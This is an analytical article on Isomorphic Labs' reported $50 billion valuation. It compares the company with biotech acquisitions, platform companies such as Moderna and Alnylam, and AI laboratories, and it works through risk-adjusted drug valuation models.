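Pfizer paid $43 billion for Seagen, which had four approved cancer medicines with combined revenue of about $2 billion a year and a technology for attaching toxic drugs to antibodies, which other companies were already licensing. The price was about a third above Seagen's market price, because buyers normally must pay a premium to gain control. Isomorphic's new investors paid a price that implies a higher total value for the company, but they did not gain control.

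Companies with younger drugs tend to sell for single-digit billions. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, listed six takeovers worth between $5 billion and $10 billion in the first half of 2026:

- Gilead bought Arcellx for $7.8 billion and Tubulis for $5 billion.
- Eli Lilly bought Centessa for $7.8 billion and Kelonia for $7 billion.
- Merck bought Terns for $6.7 billion.
- Biogen bought Apellis for $5.6 billion.

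The six companies together cost $39.9 billion, about $10 billion less than Isomorphic's reported valuation. Apellis already sold two approved drugs, while Kelonia was still in Phase 1 with a treatment that reprograms immune cells inside the body. Kelonia is the most encouraging example for Isomorphic's investors, because Lilly was willing to pay billions for a new technology with very little evidence from patients. However, prices like these often include payments due only if a drug succeeds, so the sellers may receive less.

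### Companies at the same stage

A company with only preclinical drugs is typically worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2026, according to Dogum, Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a young AI biotechnology company. That is a high price for such a new business, but it is less than 1% of Isomorphic's reported $50 billion valuation.

Isomorphic has many more programs than most preclinical companies. If each of 20 programs were worth $300 million, which would be generous for drugs that have not reached patients, they would total $6 billion, or 13% of the $45 billion pre-money valuation.

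Moderna is a better comparison because it also raised unusually large sums for a general method of making drugs, in its case from messenger RNA. When it went public in December 2018, it had 21 programs, ten of them in human trials, and its $7.5 billion valuation came to about $360 million per program. Isomorphic's pre-money valuation comes to about $2.2 billion per program, assuming it has slightly more than 20. That is about six times Moderna's figure, or closer to five times after inflation, and Isomorphic's programs are at an earlier stage.

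Early trial results can change a company's value quickly. On 9 July 2026, Forte Biosciences reported positive Phase 1b results for a drug against vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its colour. Its shares rose 78%, from about $20.60 to $36.70. They reached $50 on 24 July, and argenx then agreed to buy the company for $77 a share, or $2.2 billion, according to BioWorld. Shareholders who had bought before the results nearly quadrupled their money within weeks because the earlier price reflected the risk of failure. Isomorphic's $50 billion valuation already reflects a good deal of expected success, so good early results would probably raise it by a smaller percentage.

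### Listed prices and private prices

The main weakness of these comparisons is that traders set a listed company's price every day, while a few buyers of a small stake set Isomorphic's price once. Investors who think argenx is too expensive can push its price down by selling shares they own or have borrowed, but those who think Isomorphic is too expensive can only decline to invest, so the most optimistic investors set its price.

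The size of the stake matters less than it may seem. Isomorphic's investors bought about 10% of the company, whereas about 103,000 argenx shares, under 0.2% of that company, had traded in the United States on the day of the Stock Analysis snapshot. But thousands of other people could have traded argenx that day and chose not to, and could change their minds the next morning.

Moderna's shares fell 19% on their first day of trading, when a wider group of investors began to set the price, although nothing about its drugs had changed. A similar fall would reduce Isomorphic's valuation to about $40 billion, still more than 20 times Recursion's.

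Unlike public traders, private investors can ask to see unpublished data, so Greenoaks and Sequoia may have examined preclinical results that would make the price look more reasonable. The market values of listed companies can also change quickly. The Pharma Letter's *Top 20 biopharma firms see market cap rise* (2025) reported that the market value of UCB, a Belgian drug company, rose 40.9% in three months to $59.8 billion, helped by sales growth and a rival's failed trial. A comparison with UCB would therefore have given a very different result at the start of that summer than at the end.

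These swings make the comparisons imprecise, but they are much too small to explain a 25-fold difference. Contract terms do not explain it either, since even a fair value of $39 billion would be about 20 times Recursion's.

### Valuing a platform

Supporters of the $50 billion valuation can reply that counting current programs leaves out most of what Isomorphic owns. An ordinary biotechnology company may be worth almost nothing if its few drugs fail, but a platform company has a method for producing drugs, so it can replace the failures, learn from them and continue for decades. On this view, the 20 or so existing programs are only the first of several hundred.

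Investors had become wary of this argument before Isomorphic's latest rounds. Ben Zercher, an analyst at PitchBook, told BioSpace in May that AI drug developers had been "pushed away from platform promises and toward clinical specificity" over the previous two years. He thought Isomorphic was an exception because of its backing from Alphabet and its association with DeepMind.

Moderna provides the best support for the platform argument. Investors who bought its shares in 2018 could not have predicted its Covid-19 vaccine from its list of programs, because the disease did not yet exist. When Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna settled on a vaccine design within two days, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The company's revenue reached $18.5 billion in 2021, and its market value briefly exceeded $190 billion.

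Demand for the vaccine then fell, and Moderna's later products have sold far less. Simply Wall St's *Largest Global Pharmaceuticals & Biotech Stocks by Market Cap* (2026) valued the company at $20.2 billion on 13 April 2026, after its share price had risen 89% in a year. An investor who paid $23 a share at the listing and still held at $50.68 had earned a decent return of about 11% a year. Although Moderna had made one of the best-selling medicines in history, an investor who bought at a valuation of $50 billion would have lost about 60% by the same date.

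Recursion listed in April 2021 at about $3 billion, also on the promise that its platform would produce many drugs. It has since bought Exscientia, another AI drug designer, and raised more money, yet it was worth $1.9 billion in November 2026. The platform did produce drug programs, but Recursion dropped several of them, including REC-994, and none has reached the market.

In 2023 Moderna's share price fell by about 45% as vaccine sales shrank, while Recursion's rose by more than a quarter. Recursion had no drug on the market, but its shares rose almost 80% in a day that July after Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, invested $50 million in it. Recursion has since lost all of that gain. Support from a famous technology company can evidently raise a drug-discovery company's value well before any patient benefits, and the increase may not last.

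Alnylam is a third example, and perhaps the fairest, because its platform has produced several approved drugs without depending on a pandemic. It began in 2002 with RNA interference, a method for switching off genes, and its first drug was approved 16 years later. It now has revenue of $4.3 billion a year, but its value in spring 2026 was $40.1 billion, about a fifth less than the valuation reported for Isomorphic.

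Isomorphic could still do better than any of them. Moderna and Alnylam each depend on one broad type of drug, whereas IsoDDE can design both small molecules and antibodies, which make up most of the medicines on sale. If it also shortens the search for each drug from years to months, Isomorphic could build a portfolio much faster than Alnylam did. The platform argument therefore justifies a price well above $6 billion for the current programs. But at a $50 billion valuation, investors have to expect Isomorphic to surpass Alnylam by enough to reward them for years of waiting and a substantial risk of failure.

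### A record for biotechnology funding

The Series C is the largest venture round in biotechnology so far. Altos Labs, which works on reversing ageing in cells, had held the record since it launched with $3 billion in 2022, and Isomorphic's $2.1 billion Series B ranked second when it closed in May. BioPharma Dive treats Altos, Isomorphic and Xaira as special cases in its funding charts because their rounds account for so much of the money invested in drug discovery companies.

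Isomorphic's place in such rankings is debatable. *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* (Buntz, 2026) left it out because Alphabet still controlled at least 75% of its shares and votes. That figure may describe the British company and not Alphabet's exact stake in the whole group, since "75% or more" is also the top band on the British register of company owners. The list ranked Rakuten Medical first, with more than $809 million raised since it began, and Isomorphic raised six times that amount in November.

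*Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), a HedgeCo article, reports that drug discovery start-ups raised $23.2 billion in 2026 and credits the figure to Quartz. The article does not explain who counted the money, which companies qualified or whether the total includes the Series C. Isomorphic's two rounds that year make up 31% of the total if the Series C is included, or 25% of $28.2 billion if the $5 billion has to be added.

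Other counts also show how unusual the round is:

- S&P Global (2026) reported in March that American biotechnology companies had raised $13.3 billion from venture investors in a year, apparently 2025. Isomorphic raised more than half as much by itself in 2026.
- British biotechnology companies raised £2.6 billion of venture money in the first half of 2026, according to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high*. That includes £1.55 billion for Isomorphic's Series B. At the same exchange rate, the Series C is worth about £3.7 billion.
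- Chinese AI drug companies raised nearly 15.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or a little over $2 billion, in 57 rounds. 虎嗅网 notes that this was more than they had raised in the previous three years combined.

By September, companies that use AI accounted for half of the year's ten largest venture rounds in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, according to Eluri. But most rounds were far smaller than Isomorphic's. Enveda raised $311 million in September and Pathos AI raised $237 million in October. Boltz, whose open model Isomorphic compared with IsoDDE, raised $110 million the day after the Series C announcement. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Isomorphic's new investors, also invested in Boltz, a cheaper competitor.

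Despite the record, investors were still selective about early-stage biotechnology. Ashwin Singhania of the consultancy EY told BioPharma Dive that start-ups seeking their first funding, and those with first-time founders, found it harder to raise money than they had five years earlier. In BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026*, Zercher said many of the very large rounds were going to companies at least five years old, some of which already had drugs in trials. Isomorphic is old enough to fit that pattern but has no drug in trials.

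Zercher said in May that rounds like Isomorphic's "give tech capital a place to go in biotech", while other investors concentrate on getting drugs to patients. The Series C fits that description well. Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz made their names mainly by investing in technology companies, and they may have compared the $50 billion valuation with those of AI laboratories more than with those of argenx or Alnylam.

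## Comparison with AI companies

Isomorphic's $50 billion valuation is small compared with those of the largest AI laboratories. It is about 4% of investors' valuation of OpenAI in the month Isomorphic raised its money, and 2% to 3% of Anthropic's market value in early December 2026. But both companies have very large sales, and Isomorphic is more like the laboratories that raised billions before they had sold anything.

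### OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received $11 billion on 6 November from investors who were expected to value it at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so its share price is public.

Anthropic's total value depends on which shares are counted. For 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave almost $2.2 trillion, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion. Both used a share price of about $120, so the first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The larger count includes all potential shares, such as those that employees can still claim through options. Start-up valuations like Isomorphic's normally include these too, so $2.2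 trillion is the better comparison.

| Company and method | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own way of counting sales | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 | $50 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, counting sales as Anthropic does | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 | $70 billion | 18 |
| Anthropic, all potential shares | $2.2 trillion, 3 December 2026 | $81 billion | 27 |
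| Anthropic, smaller share count | $1.57 trillion, 3 December 2026 | $81 billion | 19 |

Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Ehsan (2026) explained in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The result for the end of October was $81 billion. Multiplying its actual third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion, which would raise the ratio from 27 to 32.

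Anthropic and OpenAI also account for sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the widely reported $70 billion revenue figure for OpenAI to an attempt to copy Anthropic's method for investors. Using that figure, OpenAI's valuation is much lower relative to its revenue than Anthropic's.

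Investors pay such high multiples because they expect sales to keep growing. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. By comparison, the biotechnology company argenx was worth 11.5 times its revenue in the spring.

### Why a revenue multiple does not work for Isomorphic

At OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue, which is 25, a company worth $50 billion would have revenue of $2 billion a year. Isomorphic's disclosed upfront payments from partners have totaled $82.5 million since it was founded. For Isomorphic to receive $2 billion a year, its partners would have to pay that total about every two weeks.

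Working in the other direction gives an equally strange answer. If Isomorphic spreads the $82.5 million over three years in its accounts, its revenue from those payments is $27.5 million a year, and

25 × $27.5 million ≈ $690 million

That is less than a seventh of the cash the company raised in November. Spreading the payments over two years instead would give about $1 billion, and over four years about $500 million, although the business would be the same.

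Payments from drug partners are also too irregular for this method. A $50 million milestone payment would add $1.25 billion to the valuation in the year it arrived, and that amount would disappear the year after. Including the undisclosed payments from Johnson & Johnson and MSD would raise the result, but a multiple is useful only if this year's revenue helps predict next year's. Isomorphic's current revenue is of very little use in predicting its future drug sales.

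### Laboratories priced before they had revenue

Several AI laboratories have raised money with little or no revenue. The table lists each company's valuation at its funding round, and the older figures may be well out of date.

| Company | Led or founded by | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion (reported) |
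| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Periodic Labs | Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers | September 2025 | $300 million | Not announced |
| Reflection AI | Former DeepMind researchers | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion (reported) |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | March 2026 | $1 billion | About $4.5 billion |
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj | April 2026 | $10 billion (reported talks) | $38 billion (reported talks) |
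| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

Isomorphic's reported valuation is higher than any of these. In November 2025, however, Bloomberg reported early talks that would have valued Thinking Machines Lab at about $50 billion, a month after the company released its first product.

These valuations are based on the prices of small stakes. AMD, a chip maker, by contrast, agreed to buy all of World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces, for $8.2 billion, Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026. World Labs' founder, Fei-Fei Li, was to become chief scientist, so AMD was evidently paying partly to hire her. Isomorphic's investors accepted a valuation about six times as high without getting control.

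Investors in these laboratories pay for much the same things as investors in Isomorphic. One is a small group of researchers with unusual records. Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees when it was valued at $32 billion, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Another is access to computing. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines" at a time when trouble at Nvidia worried some other AI companies, as Dina reported. A third is a chance at a very large market. People and governments spend well over $1 trillion a year on medicines.

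Anthropic's valuation has risen about 36-fold since March 2025, from $61.5 billion to about $2.2 trillion. If Safe Superintelligence had a 1.5% chance of reaching the same value, that chance alone would be worth about $32 billion, ignoring the wait and any shares sold later. For a drug company, a comparable success would be to match Eli Lilly, which in November 2025 became the first drug company worth $1 trillion. By the same calculation, Isomorphic would need a 5% chance of doing so to be worth $50 billion.

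So Isomorphic's odds of a spectacular success have to be more than three times as good as these laboratories'. They may be, since Isomorphic has partners, published test results and more than 20 drug programs, while most of the laboratories had no product. It also has more ways to do moderately well, because even one good drug can be worth billions. But the laboratories' valuations are weak support for Isomorphic's, since most of the laboratories have yet to prove their own investors right.

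### Selling models and selling drugs

An AI laboratory can sell a model within months of training it. Thinking Machines Lab opened its first product to customers about eight months after announcing its launch. A drug candidate discovered today would typically take 7 to 12 years to reach the market.

The wait for profits lowers a drug's value to investors even if the drug succeeds. To an investor who requires 10% a year, $1 billion of profit due in one year is worth $909 million today, and the same profit due in ten years is worth $386 million. To justify the same price, a drug that takes ten years to make a profit therefore has to earn about 2.4 times as much as an AI model that takes one year, before accounting for the drug's higher risk of failure.

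AI companies can also respond to customer feedback much faster than drug developers can. If users dislike a model, its developer can retrain it and release a better version within weeks. A drug developer that wants to change a molecule halfway through Phase 2 has to start again with a new one, and regulators will want new trials.

An AI company can sell the same trained model to lawyers, programmers and biologists. Isomorphic can use IsoDDE to design a second drug cheaply, but it or a partner must then pay for a second set of trials, and the first drug's success does little to shorten them.

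AI laboratories also have recurring costs, because customers expect a better model every few months. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 11 years of revenue at its current rate. OpenAI's commitments of more than $665 billion, which Deutscher also reported, equal about 13 years of its revenue. Income from one model can help pay for the next, whereas Isomorphic will have to fund its first trials mostly from investors' money.

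### Patents and falling prices

Isomorphic's supporters can reply that income from drugs lasts longer than income from AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for the same amount of generated text. Nobody can legally copy a patented drug in that way, and its maker can often keep the price high until the patent expires.

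This argument is stronger for Isomorphic than for companies that only sell software. Open competitors matched one of IsoDDE's published results in about five months, but a patent on a molecule that Isomorphic designs during a short lead can last 20 years. The company does not need to stay ahead forever if it turns its lead into good drugs quickly.

The 20 years of patent protection start when the company files. If it files when it discovers the candidate, 7 to 12 years of testing leave 8 to 13 years of protected sales. Many countries extend patents by up to five years to make up for some of the delay. A competitor can also patent a different molecule against the same target, as Takeda's partners did with zasocitinib. In the United States, the government can negotiate a lower price for some widely used pills nine years after approval.

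Recent results from the AI companies give the argument some support. In its filing, Anthropic warned that its growth would slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in both September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Even so, investors pay more than twice as much for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue as they did for a dollar of argenx's, so they evidently value rapid growth more than patents. Patents could justify a high price for Isomorphic's income once it exists, but they do not help the company earn that income sooner.

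### Investors in both kinds of company

Most of the large investors in Isomorphic also own shares in AI laboratories.

| Investor | Part in Isomorphic's rounds | AI laboratories it has also backed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenoaks | Co-led the Series C | Safe Superintelligence |
| Sequoia Capital | Co-led the Series C | OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Joined the Series C | OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Periodic Labs, World Labs |
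| Thrive Capital | Led the first two rounds | OpenAI |
| MGX | Joined the Series B and C | OpenAI, xAI |
| Alphabet | Parent company, joined all three | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence |

This overlap probably raised the price. An investor who bought shares in a laboratory with 20 employees at a $32 billion valuation may see $50 billion for Isomorphic as reasonable. Funds that have grown large on AI investments also need to invest very large sums, and few biotechnology companies can absorb $5 billion. But these firms have more experience than most biotechnology investors in judging AI researchers and models, so some of the higher price could reflect better knowledge of the AI side of the business.

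Investors do not always accept the valuation a company seeks. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and accepted less. By 2 December it had raised only about $11 billion of the planned $20 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) links the delay to Anthropic's listing, which gave investors public figures to check OpenAI's price against.

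Isomorphic's round was oversubscribed in the same month, despite a nervous market. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) described a sell-off in AI shares a week before the round closed. The $50 billion valuation is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of peak enthusiasm. But investors in Isomorphic had no listed company like Anthropic to compare it with, which made the price hard to check and therefore hard to argue down.

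Alphabet also sells computing, which further complicates its position. As Ehsan pointed out, some of the money it invests in Anthropic comes back as spending on its cloud services. The same may happen with Isomorphic, which plans to spend part of the Series C on computing infrastructure but has not named a supplier. An investor that expects some of its money back as sales can afford to pay more for the shares.

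### Competition from general AI laboratories

Some of these investors also own stakes in Isomorphic's competitors. OpenAI released a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in 2026 and has invested in Chai Discovery, which designs drugs with AI. Anthropic sells a version of Claude for biological research.

General models of this kind read scientific papers, suggest targets, plan experiments and operate other software. They do not directly replace IsoDDE, which predicts how molecules bind, but they could run an open program such as OpenDDE and do much of the same work for a drug company's own chemists. That would mainly threaten Isomorphic's income from design contracts, because a company with its own tools has less reason to pay upfront fees and royalties to an outside designer.

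Isomorphic's own drugs are less exposed to better general models. Such models might even help the company, which can use them to choose targets, for example. The greater danger is that hundreds of companies become able to design good molecules. Isomorphic would then face more competitors for each target, and the scarce resource would be the money and skill to run trials, where large drug companies have a long lead.

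### A fall in AI prices

High valuations of AI companies depend on profits that may not arrive. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors were still worried about whether future returns would justify the cost of AI infrastructure, The Korea Times reported. A setback at Anthropic could also hurt Amazon and Alphabet, which both own large stakes in the company and sell it computing power, as Ehsan noted. Their shares could lose value, and they could lose sales.

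Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in the offering, closed at $97 on the first day, fell below $83 within days and passed $120 two weeks after the listing. Isomorphic's shares do not trade, so its valuation will not show such swings, but its investors are exposed to the same changes in market sentiment.

A fall in AI valuations would not stop Isomorphic's work immediately, since it has just raised $5 billion and has announced no borrowing, but it would affect the next funding round. If Isomorphic raised another $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, it would sell 9.1% of the company. If the valuation fell 30% to $35 billion, it would have to sell 12.5% to raise the same amount. The investors most likely to support it would also be losing money on their stakes in AI laboratories, and Isomorphic might well need their money before its first Phase 2 results.

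## What income or pipeline would support $50 billion

Other companies' share prices may also be wrong, so comparing Isomorphic with those companies cannot establish whether it is worth $50 billion. Another approach is to calculate what its drugs would have to earn to justify that valuation.

The drug industry's usual tool for this is risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV). It multiplies each future profit or cost by the chance that the program gets that far, then converts the result into today's money. *Assessing the Value of Further Investment in R&D Using Mixed Methods*, which values a medical device, sets out the sum year by year. In slightly different notation it is

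rNPV = Σ pₜ × Cₜ / (1 + r)^t

Here Cₜ is income minus costs in year t, pₜ is the chance of reaching that year, r is the discount rate, and Σ means the sum over all years. For a drug that launches after T years, the formula shortens to

value today = p × V / (1 + r)^T − expected costs

where p is the chance of approval and V is the drug's value at launch.

### The inputs

A drug's value at launch is what its future profits are worth on the day it goes on sale. Nuijten and Capri (2024), in *Valuation of Medical Innovation Handling with Uncertainty and Risk*, assume 11 years of sales before the patent expires. At a 12% discount rate, 11 equal yearly profits are worth 5.9 times one of them, so a drug worth $5 billion at launch must make about $840 million a year in profit. If we assume that 40% of sales is left after manufacturing, marketing and tax, the drug must sell $2.1 billion a year from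 the start.

Few drugs do that well. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, a yearly study of 20 large drug companies, puts average forecast peak sales at $598 million for each drug in late-stage development. Excluding GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity medicines, the average is $353 million. On the assumptions above, a drug with sales of $598 million a year would be worth about $1.4 billion at launch.

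The usual source for drug approval rates is a study by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, which found that 7.9% of programs entering Phase 1 reached approval, based on data from 2011 to 2020. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a newer figure of 6.7%, from nearly 11,000 programs between 2014 and 2023. For cancer, one of Isomorphic's two main fields, the rate was 4.7%. The 10% that many articles quote is a little high.

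These figures all exclude programs that fail before Phase 1. If 70% of candidates pass preclinical testing, a common rule of thumb, BIO's 7.9% falls to 5.5%, the newer figure to 4.7%, and the cancer figure to 3.3%. Valuations of single therapies sometimes use higher odds. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy* used 10.1% for an experimental multiple sclerosis treatment.

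Nuijten and Capri assume approval in year 8, which now looks optimistic for a preclinical drug. Getting from Phase 1 to regulatory filing takes 100 months, up from about 93 in 2020, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Returns Grow Again, But Deloitte Warns Progress is ‘Fragile’*. Adding a year of preclinical work and a year of review brings the total to more than ten years.

Nuijten and Capri suggest a discount rate of 9% for established pharmaceutical companies and 12% for biotechnology companies. They also warn against counting a risk twice. Venture investors often aim for returns of 20% a year or more because many of their companies fail, but a calculation that already includes a 5.5% chance of success should not also use a discount rate that high.

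Cost estimates vary the most. Deloitte's average for 2025 is $2.67 billion per drug launched, including spending on failures. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of $704 million and a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion. Svennebring and Wikberg (2013) estimated in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery* that discovery makes up about 30% of the total, or roughly $15 million per compound that enters trials.

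### One program, before and after costs

Take an illustrative drug worth $5 billion at launch, eight years away, with a 5.5% chance of approval and a 12% discount rate. Before costs, it is worth

5.5% × $5 billion / 1.12^8 = $275 million / 2.476 ≈ $111 million

Twenty such programs, roughly the number Isomorphic has, would be worth $2.2 billion, about 5% of the $45 billion pre-money valuation. They would be worth $1.3 billion at the cancer success rate. At the original success rate but with a ten-year wait, they would be worth $1.8 billion.

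Costs reduce this further. For one program, the right deduction is the cost of each stage multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Deloitte's $2.67 billion is the wrong figure to subtract because it includes other programs' failures. The stage costs below are assumptions, and the trial pass rates come from the BIO study.

| Stage | Starts in year | Cost if reached | Chance of reaching it | Chance of passing | Expected cost in today's money |
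|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 0 | $10 million | 100% | 70% | $10 million |
| Phase 1 | 1 | $20 million | 70% | 52% | $12.5 million |
| Phase 2 | 2 | $50 million | 36% | 29% | $14.5 million |
| Phase 3 | 4 | $250 million | 11% | 58% | $16.7 million |
| Review | 7 | Small | 6% | 91% | Ignored |
| Total | | | | | $54 million |

After costs, the program is worth $57 million, and 20 such programs are worth $1.1 billion. The assumed costs, plus $15 million for discovery, come to about $1.5 billion per approved drug when divided by the chance of success. That is well below Deloitte's average, so the assumptions are not especially pessimistic.

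A drug with average sales would do worse. At $1.4 billion on launch, it would be worth $32 million before costs and lose $22 million after them. This fits Deloitte's finding that large companies can expect a return of only 7.0% a year on their late-stage drugs, or 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs, both below the 12% in the example.

The value left after costs is often a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest change in either can have a large effect on it. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* valued a treatment for Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, at $14.2 million, based on a 23% chance of success and a $90 million development cost. Adding a tax credit and a priority review voucher, which a company can sell or use to get a faster review, raised the value to $46.4 million.

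The example also assumes that Isomorphic keeps all of the drug's value. Fortune reported that the company planned to license out its drugs after early trials. If a partner paid for Phase 3 and Isomorphic kept 40% of the value at launch, its share would be worth $44 million. Subtracting the $37 million cost of the earlier stages would leave $7 million a program, not counting any payment from the partner on signing.

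### Better odds and a faster launch

Investors in Isomorphic are betting that its drugs are more likely than usual to be approved. If the chance of approval were 50%, each program would be worth about $1 billion before costs, and 20 programs would be worth $20 billion. If those programs also launched four years sooner, they would be worth $32 billion.

A 50% chance of approval for a drug entering preclinical testing requires extraordinary success rates at every stage, such as 90% in preclinical testing, 90% in Phase 1, 75% in Phase 2, 85% in Phase 3 and 97% at the final review. In Vivo puts the current Phase 2 rate at 28%. Costs would also rise, because far more drugs would reach the expensive Phase 3 trials.

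| Chance of approval | Years to launch | 20 programs before costs | 20 programs after costs | Left to explain, out of $45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8 | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $43.9 billion |
| 50% | 8 | $20.2 billion | $17.1 billion | $27.9 billion |
| 50% | 4 | $31.8 billion | $28.1 billion | $16.9 billion |

The last row would mean about ten drugs on sale by the end of 2030, several years before Isomorphic's first approval is likely. Even then, more than a third of the pre-money valuation would have to come from something other than the current programs. Partner payments and leftover cash could supply a few billion dollars at most, so the rest would have to come from programs that Isomorphic has not begun.

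### Programs that do not exist yet

A simple formula gives the number of new programs required. If Isomorphic produces N drug candidates a year, starting next year and continuing indefinitely, and each is worth v when it enters preclinical testing, then the whole series is worth

N × v / r

At ordinary odds, v is the $57 million calculated above minus $15 million for discovery, or $42 million. For the series to be worth $43.9 billion at a 12% discount rate, Isomorphic would need about 124 new candidates a year. Seven of those would reach approval, and each would need $2.1 billion in annual sales. Once every stage was running, the company would spend over $10 billion a year on research and trials, about as much as Novartis.

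At a 50% chance of approval, four new candidates a year would be enough. The price is therefore extremely sensitive to the success rate, and Isomorphic has no evidence from patients yet about what its rate will be. Investors can reasonably consider $50 billion cheap or absurdly high, depending on whether they expect a 50% success rate or the industry's average.

### Sales and royalties

A rougher method is to ask how much a company would have to sell each year to be worth $50 billion today. At five to six times yearly sales, roughly the multiples of Regeneron and BeOne, Isomorphic would need $8 billion to $10 billion of sales a year, or 14 to 17 drugs with Deloitte's average peak sales. At argenx's multiple of 11.5, it would need $4.3 billion.

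If partners sell the drugs, Isomorphic would earn royalties, which warrant a higher multiple than sales because they are nearly all profit. At 15 times royalty income, a $50 billion valuation would require about $3.3 billion of royalties a year. At a 10% royalty rate, partners would have to sell about $33 billion of Isomorphic's drugs a year, roughly what MSD's Keytruda was on course to sell in 2026.

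The multiple of 15 is a generous assumption. It requires royalties to grow by 5.3% a year forever if investors require a 12% annual return. A royalty on a single drug ends with the patent, and 11 years of constant payments are worth only 5.9 times the yearly amount. At that multiple, partners would need sales of $84 billion a year to support the valuation. The right multiple for a company that keeps replacing old drugs with new ones is probably between the two.

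### The return investors need

Both methods describe a business that would be worth $50 billion now. The new investors will have to wait years for Isomorphic to become such a business, so they need it to be worth much more than $50 billion by then. The table shows the value Isomorphic must reach in ten years for different yearly returns. The last column assumes that the company sells 10% of itself in each of two later rounds, which leaves today's shareholders with 81%.

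| Yearly return | Required value in ten years | Required value after two more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $155 billion | $192 billion |
| 15% | $202 billion | $250 billion |
| 20% | $310 billion | $382 billion |

For investors to earn 15% a year over ten years, Isomorphic would have to be worth $202 billion by late 2036. Moderna's market value peaked at just over $190 billion, during the pandemic. At five to six times sales, a value of $202 billion requires yearly sales of $34 billion to $40 billion. Isomorphic will probably have one or two recently launched products by then, if any. The return would depend more on what other investors still expected from the company, perhaps at a stock market listing, than on what it earned.

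The returns in the table are also averages over good and bad outcomes. If Isomorphic had a one-in-four chance of succeeding and was otherwise worthless, a successful Isomorphic would have to be worth $621 billion, before any dilution, to give investors 12% a year on average. A liquidation preference would slightly reduce investors' losses in the bad outcomes.

### Hundreds of drugs a year

Hassabis's goal of "hundreds of drugs a year", which Dina reported, would be unrealistic for approved drugs, because Isomorphic alone would have to launch more than twice as many as the whole industry does now. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* counted 79 launches of new drugs worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 70 to 80 a year for the next five years.

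At Deloitte's average cost per drug, developing 200 approved drugs a year would cost $534 billion. That is more than the $306 billion that *The Breakdown*, a Private Ledger newsletter article on Isomorphic, cites as the world's total spending on drug research and development in 2024.

The number of approvals can rise, however. It has nearly doubled since the period between 2000 and 2010, when the FDA approved only 25 new drugs a year. The FDA can review only the drugs that companies submit, and a shortage of drugs that work has so far limited approvals.

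Trial capacity might be sufficient for hundreds of candidates a year. If 200 candidates a year entered preclinical testing and failed at the usual rates, about 140 would start Phase 1 each year, 73 Phase 2 and 21 Phase 3. With one trial per candidate in each phase, Isomorphic would need 234 trials a year. The Consulting Report's *IQVIA Report Reveals Key Improvements in Biopharma R&D Metrics* gives a worldwide total of 5,318 trials for 2024, so Isomorphic's trials would equal about 4% of that total.

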